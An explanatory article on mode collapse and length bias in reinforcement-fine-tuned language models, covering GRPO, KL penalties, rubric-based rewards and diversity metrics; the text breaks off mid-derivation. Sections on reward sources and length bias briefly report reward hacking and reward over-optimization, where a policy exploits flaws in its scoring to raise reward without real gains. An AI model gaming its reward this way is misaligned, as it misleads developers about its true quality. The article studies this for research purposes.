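# Mode collapse and length bias in reinforcement-fine-tuned language models

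## What are reinforcement fine-tuning, mode collapse and length bias?

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a language model further on its own sampled outputs, each of which receives a numerical reward. Developers use it late in training to make answers more helpful or better reasoned. The reward usually rises, as intended, but there are often two side effects. In mode collapse, the outputs concentrate on a few kinds even though others would be equally good, and in length inflation, they grow longer without getting correspondingly better.

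A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program builds an output by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Pretraining on a very large body of text sets the initial probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then adjust them by training the model to imitate example answers token by token. Reinforcement fine-tuning works on whole responses and pushes the model towards better ones and away from worse ones, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). It doesn't give the model an answer to imitate.

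### One training step

The model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A training step begins when the policy generates several answers to the same prompt. Each answer is a *rollout*, and together they form a group. For example, the policy might generate a group of four answers to "Why are the leaves of my houseplant turning yellow?" In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 rollouts per prompt when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions.

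A reward function then gives each rollout a number. Suppose answers A, B, C and D receive 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. The training algorithm converts these rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better each rollout scored than the average of its group. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

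The four rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.28, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network to estimate how well the policy should do on a prompt. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO to avoid the overhead of this network. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

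Under this formula, advantages depend only on how rewards compare within the group. Rewards of 0.64, 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61 would give practically the same advantages as the four above, so a slight but consistent preference in the reward function can affect the policy as much as a strong one. If all four rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt in that step.

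The update then raises the probability of the tokens in A and B and lowers the probability of those in C and D, in proportion to the advantages. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so the update reinforces a good answer's opening pleasantry along with its diagnosis. GRPO also uses PPO's clipping rule, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its value when the policy generated the rollout.

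Clipping restrains a single update, but many updates in a row can still carry the policy a long way from the model that training began with. The *KL penalty* is a cost on that drift (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two statisticians who devised the measure). To compute it, one takes outputs that the policy writes, divides the probability that the policy gives each of them by the probability that the starting model gave it, and averages the logarithm of the ratio. An answer whose probability has gone from 0.1 to 0.4 contributes ln 4, about 1.39, each time the policy writes it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, write the goal of reinforcement fine-tuning as

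$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_0$ the starting model; the exact optimum reweights the starting model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets the reward dominate. Many GRPO implementations set $\beta$ to zero and so drop the penalty altogether, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). Even where developers keep it, the penalty measures distance from the starting model, which is a different thing from variety. If the starting model already gives nearly the same answer every time, staying close to it preserves the sameness.

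### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is a score from a second model, called a *reward model*. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train the reward model to predict which response people prefer. This method is useful for qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can specify, such as tact.

A learned reward model is unnecessary when a program can verify the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose reward consisted of two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for the required format. For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its result in a box so that a rule could compare it with the known solution. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them open to *reward hacking*, in which a policy gets a high score by exploiting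 flaws in the scoring. Developers also combine the two kinds of reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the last training stage of the full DeepSeek-R1 used automatic checks for reasoning and learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety.

Many tasks have neither a checkable answer nor a large stock of human comparisons. For these, a developer can use a model, called a *judge*, to score outputs against a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria, often weighted. Here is an invented rubric for the houseplant question, with the answers that satisfy each criterion.

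| Criterion | Weight | Answers that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Names overwatering as a likely cause | 3 | A, B, C |
| Explains how to tell whether the soil is too wet | 2 | A, B |
| Mentions at least one other possible cause | 2 | A, D |
| Uses plain language | 1 | A, B, C |

The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight, here 8. Answer B meets criteria with a combined weight of 6, so its reward is 0.75. Gunjal and colleagues note that an automatic check is a special case of this scheme, a rubric with one criterion that a program can verify. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single overall score, which produced their strongest results.

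A reward from any of these sources is a proxy for what the developers want. Zhang and colleagues call it *reward over-optimization* when the proxy score keeps rising during training while true quality falls. Length inflation can be an example of this, but mode collapse can occur even when the reward is accurate, because a policy can settle on one excellent answer and neglect ten others that are just as good.

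### Mode collapse

A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, which for a language model means a kind of output that comes up often. A request to name a cat leaves room for a great many, because hundreds of names would serve. Mode collapse is the concentration of the policy on a few of them although other equally good ones exist. (*Model* collapse is a separate problem, the decay of models that learn from text generated by other models.)

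A model can lose two kinds of diversity. *Within-prompt diversity* is how much repeated samples for one prompt differ from each other. A model that has lost it might suggest "Luna" in nine out of ten fresh conversations when asked for a cat's name. *Across-prompt diversity* is how much outputs for different prompts differ from each other. A model that has lost it might write a wedding toast, a complaint to the council and a bedtime story that all run to five paragraphs and end on the same uplifting note.

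A policy can lose diversity within prompts while keeping it across prompts, or the reverse. A policy that always suggests the name Luna for a cat and Rex for a dog has no within-prompt diversity, but its answers still depend on the question. Another policy might draw at random from the same twenty stock replies for every prompt. Its samples for any one prompt would look varied, and the collapse would be visible only when comparing responses to different prompts.

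Diversity is useful when the prompt leaves the choice open. Training also relies on it, because identical rollouts normally earn identical rewards and so have zero advantage. When only one answer is correct, the samples should agree on it. Every sample for 17 × 24 should end in 408, though the working may differ. An uncertain model does not always need to vary its answers either. If it gives a claim an 80 per cent chance of being true, it should answer "probably" each time, rather than "yes" in four conversations and "no" in the fifth.

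### The history of the term

The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training two networks against each other, a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that tries to tell those images from real ones. They warned of a failure they called "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many random inputs to the same image. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the later name, "mode collapse", refers to the generator reproducing only a few of the many modes of the real data.

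Goodfellow wrote in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that complete collapse was rare in generative adversarial networks but partial collapse was common, with a generator producing many images with the same colours or textures, or several views of the same dog. This often limited the networks to tasks that need only a small number of distinct outputs. The mechanism does not fully apply to language models. A discriminator keeps learning, and once it can reject the output the generator currently concentrates on, the generator moves to another, so training may cycle through the modes one at a time. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the reward function usually stays fixed, so no similar process moves the model away from an output it has concentrated on.

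The term "mode collapse" caught on for language models with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post published in November 2022 by a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture who wrote as "janus". The post was about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the model gave almost the same non-committal answer every time, often with a probability above 99 per cent on a token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, whereas the untuned model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Janus also raised the temperature, a sampling setting that flattens the probabilities as it increases. A value of 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before it became usefully varied.

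The title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally ended with "due to RLHF". Janus later added a correction at the top of the post, saying that several credible sources had indicated that text-davinci-002 was never trained with RLHF. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning. The observations about the model remained valid, but they were no longer evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning.

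A follow-up from the same company, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested the random-number prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 was gone. Across four prompts, the author found that the untuned model did not consistently spread its probability more widely than the tuned ones, and suggested that RLHF's KL penalty might keep the spread near its original level. Four prompts is a small sample, and the author conceded that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did show narrower probabilities after RLHF. One commenter objected to the measurement, recalling a model that OpenAI had over-trained on positive sentiment until every story ended in a wedding party. Such stories can look varied token by token and still all end the same way. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a reference page, applies the term to diversity lost after either RLHF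 or instruction-tuning, so the term as now used does not imply a particular cause.

### Length bias and length inflation

*Length bias* is the tendency of a reward or training objective to favour longer outputs regardless of their quality. *Length inflation* is growth in the policy's output length during training without a matching gain in quality. Bias can cause inflation. A tester can test for bias in a reward function without training a model, by scoring the same answer with and without padding. Identifying inflation requires measuring both output length and quality over a training run.

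Reward models trained on preferences are known to learn length bias. Gunjal and colleagues give response length as their first example of the superficial features that such models overfit, and Lambert lists length bias among the unexpected difficulties of RLHF.

*R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of length bias by introducing it on purpose. While training instruction-tuned models to reason about images, the researchers added a reward for longer responses, hoping this would lead to deeper reasoning. Average length grew substantially, but accuracy on the benchmark stayed roughly level.

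Longer responses can also be useful. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training as its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose, although its reward contained no term for length. DeepSeek attributes the growth to the model learning to spend more steps on hard problems. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports results consistent with that explanation. It compares the output lengths of DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a model trained to evaluate other models' responses, before and after reinforcement learning. Length rose most on reasoning tasks, where performance also improved greatly, but barely rose on chat and fell slightly on safety.

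Reinforcement fine-tuning does not always lengthen outputs. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that median output length fell for the models Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B during training with a reward for correct code.

### Rubric generators

A person can write a rubric, but training may need thousands. A *rubric generator* is a model that writes a rubric for a given prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines it more formally as a mapping from the prompt, together with details such as its subject area and language, to either a single rubric or a probability distribution over rubrics. The survey contrasts these prompt-specific rubrics with a *constitution*, a fixed set of principles that applies to every prompt.

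Gunjal and colleagues used two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. For comparison, they trained a policy on one list of generic criteria for all prompts. It did worse, which they attribute to generic criteria missing what a particular prompt requires. *Prompt-specificity* is the degree to which a rubric's criteria depend on the prompt they were written for. In the houseplant rubric, the criterion about overwatering is highly specific, while the one about plain language would fit almost any question.

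Developers can also train the rubric generator by reinforcement fine-tuning. The generator is then the policy, and each rollout is a rubric. If the generator loses within-prompt diversity, it writes nearly the same rubric each time it is given the same question about a houseplant, which may be harmless if the rubric is good. Losing across-prompt diversity is more serious, because the houseplant question and a question about a tax return then get the same criteria. Length inflation means that the generator writes more criteria, or wordier ones, without improving the grading.

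## How are diversity and length measured?

If a rubric generator starts writing more criteria than before, or the same ones for every prompt, a program can measure the change by counting or comparing outputs. The easiest measures to compute are counts, such as tokens per output, criteria per rubric and words per criterion. Counts describe the size of outputs but not their content. Measures of content compare outputs by their wording, by numerical representations of their meaning, or by the kind of answer they give. Any of these scores can change while the policy stays the same, because the number of samples, the sampling temperature and the length of the texts may also affect it.

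### Counts and their variance

For $n$ outputs with counts $k_1,\dots,k_n$ and mean $\bar{k}$, the variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(k_i-\bar{k})^2.$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ is the square root of the variance. Dividing it by the mean gives the *coefficient of variation*, which helps in comparing models whose typical lengths differ. For example, the coefficient is 0.25 for a model with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, and also for one with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 100. Criteria per rubric and words per criterion need separate counts, because a 120-word rubric can have six criteria of 20 words or ten of 12.

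Suppose a generator writes three rubrics for prompt A, with 4, 5 and 6 criteria, and three for prompt B, with 8, 9 and 10. The six counts have a mean of 7 and a variance of 4.67. The *law of total variance* splits that figure into a part within prompts and a part between them. With $K$ for the count and $x$ for the prompt,

$$\operatorname{Var}(K) = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(K \mid x)\right] + \operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[K \mid x]\right).$$

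The counts for each prompt have a variance of 0.67, which is the first term. The prompt means are 5 and 9, each 2 away from the overall mean, so the second term is 4 and the total is 4.67. If the same six counts are instead split into 4, 8 and 9 for prompt A and 5, 6 and 10 for prompt B, the total is still 4.67, but both prompts have a mean of 7, so all of the variance lies within prompts. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) computes each diversity statistic separately for every question and then averages over questions, to keep differences between questions out of its results.

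Small samples distort both terms. Dividing by $n$ underestimates a variance on average, by a third with three rubrics per prompt. Dividing by $n-1$ corrects this and gives 1 instead of 0.67 for each prompt above, but the two terms no longer add up exactly to the total variance. Over many prompts, the between-prompt term tends to be too large, because averages of a few rubrics differ by chance even if the generator treats every prompt alike.

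Temperature also affects counts, because a model ends its output by sampling a special end token, and temperature changes that token's probability at each step. Whether outputs get longer or shorter depends on the model. A cap on output length cuts off the longest outputs, which lowers the mean and variance. A required range for the number of criteria, such as the 7 to 20 in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, also limits the spread of the counts.

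Some researchers treat variation in length as a kind of diversity. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) reports the spread of response lengths alongside its measures of vocabulary, and finds that lengths vary less when the prompt asks the model to answer as a particular person.

### Shared words

The oldest measure of vocabulary is the *type-token ratio*, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. *Distinct-n* extends it to n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ neighbouring words:

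$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}.$$

Researchers measure within-prompt diversity by pooling several outputs for the same prompt and computing a single ratio. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) pools ten outputs per prompt.

Pairwise measures compare two outputs at a time. *Jaccard overlap* divides the number of words that two outputs share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores a translation by the fraction of its n-grams, usually one to four words long, that also occur in a reference translation. *Self-BLEU* scores each output using the model's other outputs as the references, so a high value means low diversity.

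The following table applies the four measures to two invented pairs of answers about the yellowing houseplant.

| Two outputs | Type-token ratio | Distinct-2 | Jaccard overlap | BLEU overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The soil is too wet" and "The soil is too dry" | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "Let the pot dry out" and "Water it less often" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the second sentence contains four of the first sentence's five words, three of its four word pairs, two of its three triples and one of its two four-word sequences. The BLEU score is the geometric mean of those fractions, 0.67. The full formula also lowers the score of an output shorter than its reference. Despite this overlap, the two sentences give opposite diagnoses, while the sentences in the second row give much the same advice with no words in common. Word-based measures are good at finding stock phrases,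 but outputs with low overlap can be paraphrases of each other.

Pooled ratios such as distinct-2 fall as the number of samples grows, because new outputs reuse old words. Ten copies of one answer have about a tenth of the distinct-2 score of a single copy, so scores from five samples and from ten are not comparable. The average overlap between pairs of outputs does not change systematically with the number of samples. Self-BLEU rises with more samples if each output is compared with all the others at once, because every additional output adds n-grams that can match. A higher temperature usually raises lexical diversity by making unlikely words more common, but incoherent text can also have very high lexical diversity.

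### Correcting for text length

The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, even if the content stays as varied, because a writer has a limited vocabulary and must repeat words such as "the". *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) notes that distinct-n has the same problem. This bias matters for fine-tuned models, which often write longer answers than the models they started from. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) warns that a measure that favours short texts may make such a model look less diverse only because its answers are longer.

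*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) shows how much length affects diversity scores for news articles by human journalists. Its n-gram score adds up the distinct-n ratios for $n$ from 1 to 4, so the maximum is 4. Whole articles, averaging 452 words, scored 2.64, while their first three sentences, averaging 76 words, scored 3.04. This difference of 0.4 is about as large as the one between the most and least diverse of the six language models compared. Across all the texts, all type-token scores correlated strongly with length, pairwise similarity scores moderately, and self-BLEU only weakly.

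A crude way to control for length is to cut every text to the length of the shortest, which can change the ranking. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* measured how much a file-compression program could shrink each model's pooled summaries, since repetitive text compresses well. StableLM's summaries, which were the longest, compressed the most at full length, but Llama-2's did after truncation. Truncation also hides any repetition near the end of a long text, and adding a model to the comparison can require recomputing every score.

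Several other corrections keep the amount of text constant. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) averages the type-token ratios of ten random 20,000-token samples from each collection of dialogues. The *moving-average type-token ratio* slides a window of fixed size along a text and averages the ratio over all positions. *Beware of Words* (2024) applies it to each essay separately, which measures repetition within an essay but not across essays, so a policy that wrote the same essay every time would get a high score if that essay had a varied vocabulary.

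*Expectation-adjusted distinct* (EAD) changes the denominator instead. With $U$ different n-grams among $C$ in total, and $V$ possible n-grams, it is

$$\text{EAD-}n = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right)}.$$

The denominator is the expected number of different n-grams in $C$ random draws if all $V$ possible n-grams were equally likely. This correction is small for modern models. For ten outputs of 500 tokens each and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the expected number is 4,877 out of 5,000, so EAD-1 is only 2.5 per cent higher than distinct-1. For pairs of tokens, $V$ is ten billion and the correction is almost zero. Real language repeats common words much more than uniform random draws would, so much of the length effect must remain.

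Comparing only outputs of similar length avoids a formula but loses data. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) had to drop 111 of its 300 prompts to obtain length-matched responses. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead controls length during training, using a penalty in the GRPO reward to keep stories about as long as those of the instruction-tuned model it uses for comparison. It does this on the grounds that there is no reliable way to correct a judge's scores for length afterwards. The paper concedes that variation in length can be a desirable form of diversity, which the penalty may suppress.

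### Embedding distance

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. One common measure of diversity is the mean distance over all pairs of $N$ outputs,

$$Q = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(1-\cos(y_i,y_j)\right).$$

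Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that $Q$ equals the total variance for vectors of length 1. The law of total variance therefore applies to meanings as well as counts, and $Q$ splits into within-prompt and between-prompt parts in the same way. The sum in $Q$ includes each output paired with itself, at distance zero. Multiplying by $N/(N-1)$ corrects for these pairs and raises the result by 2 per cent for 50 samples and 11 per cent for ten.

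The average distance between outputs can be well above zero even when most of them are identical. If a group contains five identical answers and one unrelated answer with a cosine of 0 to the rest, the mean pairwise distance is 0.33. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains a model with a reward for diversity, measures the distance from each response to its nearest neighbour in the group, which is zero for all five copies. Nearest-neighbour distances shrink as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to contain a similar response.

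Cosine similarity has no natural threshold for low diversity. Jiang and colleagues (2025) treated a cosine above 0.8 as a sign that responses to a prompt converge, and compared their results with pairs of responses to unrelated prompts, where the median cosine is about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median for those pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified ideas. When one pair shared an idea and another didn't, the pair that shared an idea had the higher cosine about 73 per cent of the time. All of these responses came from models, so a common style may account for part of the similarity. Measuring how much would require human answers to the same prompts.

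Distance is also only one aspect of spread. Among the twelve topics for which Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors, "time" had the smallest mean distance within each model. But it was among the two most diverse topics on measures of how many directions the vectors vary in, because the many river metaphors differed slightly from one another in many directions.

Length affects diversity scores based on embeddings less predictably than those based on word counts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared average length and embedding diversity on 15 tasks and found no consistent relation. Answers averaged 137 words on one set of mathematics problems and 142 on a set of trick questions, but their diversity scores were 0.128 and 0.262. Because this comparison is between tasks, it doesn't show whether lengthening the answers to a single task would change the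 score.

The same paper measured how sampling settings affect the diversity of an untuned model's outputs. It lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 and raised *top-p*, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, from 0.7 to 0.95. Together, these changes reduced embedding diversity by 11 per cent, EAD by 18 per cent and a measure of logical disagreement between outputs by 3 per cent. Raising top-p admits more tokens, which works against the lower temperature, so the effect of temperature alone is probably larger.

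### Kinds of answer

Counting the different kinds of answer a model gives comes closer to measuring its modes. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) puts two outputs in the same class if a user who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names are in the same class, and differences in style, tone or length do not count. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts that invite varied answers, such as requests for a riddle or a capital city in Africa.

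The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier to recognise equivalent pairs. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79 of the other 100. For each prompt, a model produces ten outputs at temperature 1. A program uses the classifier to compare each new output with one random member of every existing class, adds it to the first class that matches, and opens a new class if none does. The final number of classes is $\text{distinct}_k$, here with $k=10$. Classifier errors can split one class or merge two, and the result can depend on the order of the outputs.

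NoveltyBench combines variety with quality in a second score, $\text{utility}_k$. It assumes a user who asks for another answer with probability $p=0.8$ each time and gets nothing from a repeat:

$$\text{utility}_k = \frac{w_1 n_1 u_1 + \dots + w_k n_k u_k}{w_1 + \dots + w_k}, \qquad w_i = p^{\,i-1},$$

where $w_i$ is the chance that the user gets as far as output $i$, $u_i$ is the quality of that output on a scale of 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if its class is new and 0 otherwise. Ten different perfect answers score 10, and ten copies of one perfect answer score 2.24. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) objects that the formula penalises answers for arriving late. A new class has a weight of 0.8 in second place and only 0.21 in eighth. That paper prefers to measure how much of the range of valid answers a set covers, in whatever order.

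A plain count of classes treats rare and common ones alike. If ten samples split 7, 2 and 1, they contain three classes, but a user would mostly see one. The *effective number* of classes takes account of the shares $p_c$, through the exponential of their entropy:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c\right).$$

If three classes have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 and the effective number of classes is 2.23. The effective number would be 3 if the classes were equally common.

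Another effective number is the inverse of the probability that two independent outputs fall in the same class. In this example, the probability is $0.7^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.54$ and its inverse is 1.85, which is lower than 2.23 because squaring gives more weight to the common class. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) call this probability *collision* and divide the model's collision probability by that of the people it is supposed to imitate. A ratio of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective choices as they do, and a ratio below 1 means that its outputs vary more than theirs. Unlike the other scores, this ratio has a reference point, but it can only be used when a suitable population exists.

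*Know Thy Reasoner* uses the *Vendi score* as its main measure, which does not require classes. The score takes the eigenvalues of a table of pairwise similarities, divides them by the number of samples, and computes an effective number from the results. If similarity is 1 within classes and 0 between them, the 7, 2 and 1 split again gives 2.23. Similarities based on embeddings give a lower result. Two answers with a cosine of 0.7, which is typical of different ideas for the same prompt, count as 1.53 modes.

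All these numbers depend on how one defines the classes and how one treats a long answer that lists several options. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 132 of 750 responses to a request for a metaphor about time listed several. Counting every metaphor gave an effective number of 6.23, and keeping only the responses with a single metaphor gave 1.86.

More samples reveal more classes. A class with a probability of 5 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of appearing at least once in ten samples and a 99 per cent chance in a hundred. The effective number of classes rises less, since rare classes contribute little to it. A higher temperature tends to increase both the number of classes found and the effective number. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues describe their temperature of 1 as the best case for diversity, because most commercial services use a lower default or exclude unlikely tokens.

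### Success in repeated attempts

For tasks with checkable answers, researchers often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, chosen at random from the $n$, are all wrong. With two correct answers among ten, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78.

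A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 0.5 for every $k$. A model that solves each problem in half of its attempts has the same pass@1, but its pass@5 is 0.97. The difference shows only that the second model's attempts vary in whether they succeed. A model that finds ten different proofs of a theorem gets the same perfect score as one that repeats a single proof, and a model can also raise its pass@k just by getting more accurate. *Know Thy Reasoner* calls pass rates an indirect way to study diversity, and adds that some of the variety among responses consists of different ways to fail.

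Estimating pass@k requires at least $k$ attempts per problem. With exactly $k$ attempts, the estimate is very noisy because each problem scores either 0 or 1. A temperature near zero makes attempts nearly identical and brings pass@k close to pass@1. Solutions cut off by a limit on output length count as failures.

### Signals logged during training

Computing embeddings or classes at every training step is expensive, so developers often rely on quantities that the training program already has. The commonest is *token entropy*. At each position, the policy has a probability $p_a$ for every possible next token $a$, and the entropy is

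$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a.$$

Token entropy is zero when one token is certain and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when two tokens each have probability 1/2. The program averages it over all positions in the rollouts. Because entropy is computed from the full set of token probabilities, even one rollout gives a value, though a single rollout visits only some of the contexts the policy might reach.

Averaging entropy over tokens hides where the uncertainty lies. If the first token of a 100-token answer decides between two equally likely diagnoses and the other 99 follow automatically, the entropy is 0.69 nats at the first position but only 0.007 on average. The average would be half that if the answer were twice as long. Summing the entropy over positions and averaging over rollouts gives the entropy of whole responses, which *Forty Shades of Blue* uses to describe how a policy narrows. This sum tends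 to rise with length. Varied wording at every position raises both the per-token average and the sum, even when the ideas stay the same.

Entropy depends on the sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. At temperature 2, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy rises to 0.56. Entropy values from different runs are therefore comparable only if they are computed at the same temperature.

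The *standard deviation of reward within a group* is also available, because GRPO divides by it to compute advantages. It measures variation in reward, so four different answers with the same reward give zero, and a judge that scores inconsistently can produce a positive value from identical answers. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, its expected square is largest when the policy succeeds half the time, so a decline may mean that the policy has mastered the prompts. Larger groups give steadier estimates, and lower temperatures usually give smaller values. If the reward depends on length, differences in length also contribute to the standard deviation.

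Developers can also log the *share of groups* whose rewards are all equal, since the policy learns nothing from them. For a reward of 0 or 1, a success probability $s$ and $G$ independent rollouts, the chance of an equal group is

$$s^G+(1-s)^G.$$

With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate of 90 per cent, the share of groups in which every rollout gets the same reward is 0.66 for groups of four and 0.19 for groups of 16, for the same policy. Lowering the temperature tends to make the rollouts more alike and the share larger. Length affects the share mainly through the reward, for instance when a token cap makes every rollout for a hard problem fail. With finely graded rewards, exact ties are rare, so the share can stay near zero even when the rewards in each group differ only in the third decimal place.

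## Why does maximising reward narrow a model's outputs?

Reinforcement fine-tuning can narrow a model's outputs even when the reward is accurate and training works as intended. The training objective does not reward variety, and under a weak KL penalty, a small difference in reward can make one good answer hundreds of times as common as another. Learning from samples narrows outputs further, because common answers receive more reinforcement than rare ones, which may not be sampled at all. If the reward comes from human preferences, it may also favour familiar text. Researchers have proved some of these effects for simplified models of training, while others remain hypotheses.

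### No credit for variety

Without a KL penalty, the goal of training is to maximise the expected reward, which for one prompt is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y).$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of output $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward. Suppose two answers to the houseplant question both earn the maximum reward of 1. A policy has an expected reward of 1 whether it always gives the first answer or gives each answer half of the time. If the second answer earns 0.99 instead, the even split has an expected reward of 0.995, and only a policy that always gives the first answer still gets 1. Dividing probability among several outputs therefore keeps expected reward at its maximum only if those outputs tie exactly for the highest reward.

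This arithmetic holds for any model and any reward, but it describes only the best possible policy. It doesn't show that training reaches that policy, or that a model will stop producing one of two tied answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* makes the stronger claim that maximising expected reward alone gradually concentrates a policy on a few responses, even when many others earn comparable rewards. The arithmetic supports this claim when the rewards are close but unequal, but concentration among exactly tied responses has to be explained by how training proceeds.

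Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains a model to match the variety in its example answers. If 30 per cent of the example answers blame poor drainage, a model that imitates them perfectly will blame poor drainage 30 per cent of the time. Real models can produce too little variety or too much. Skobelev and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning has no inherent tendency towards either, and that the direction of the error depends on the model and the dataset.

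### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ changes the optimum. With $\pi_0$ for the starting model, the objective for one prompt becomes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

To find the maximum, one can write $r(y)$ as $\beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and move it inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

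The denominator would be a policy if its values added up to 1. Let $Z$ be their actual sum, and divide by it to get

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective is then

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Each answer's probability is its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the total is 1. The rescaling cancels out when one compares two answers $a$ and $b$:

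$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

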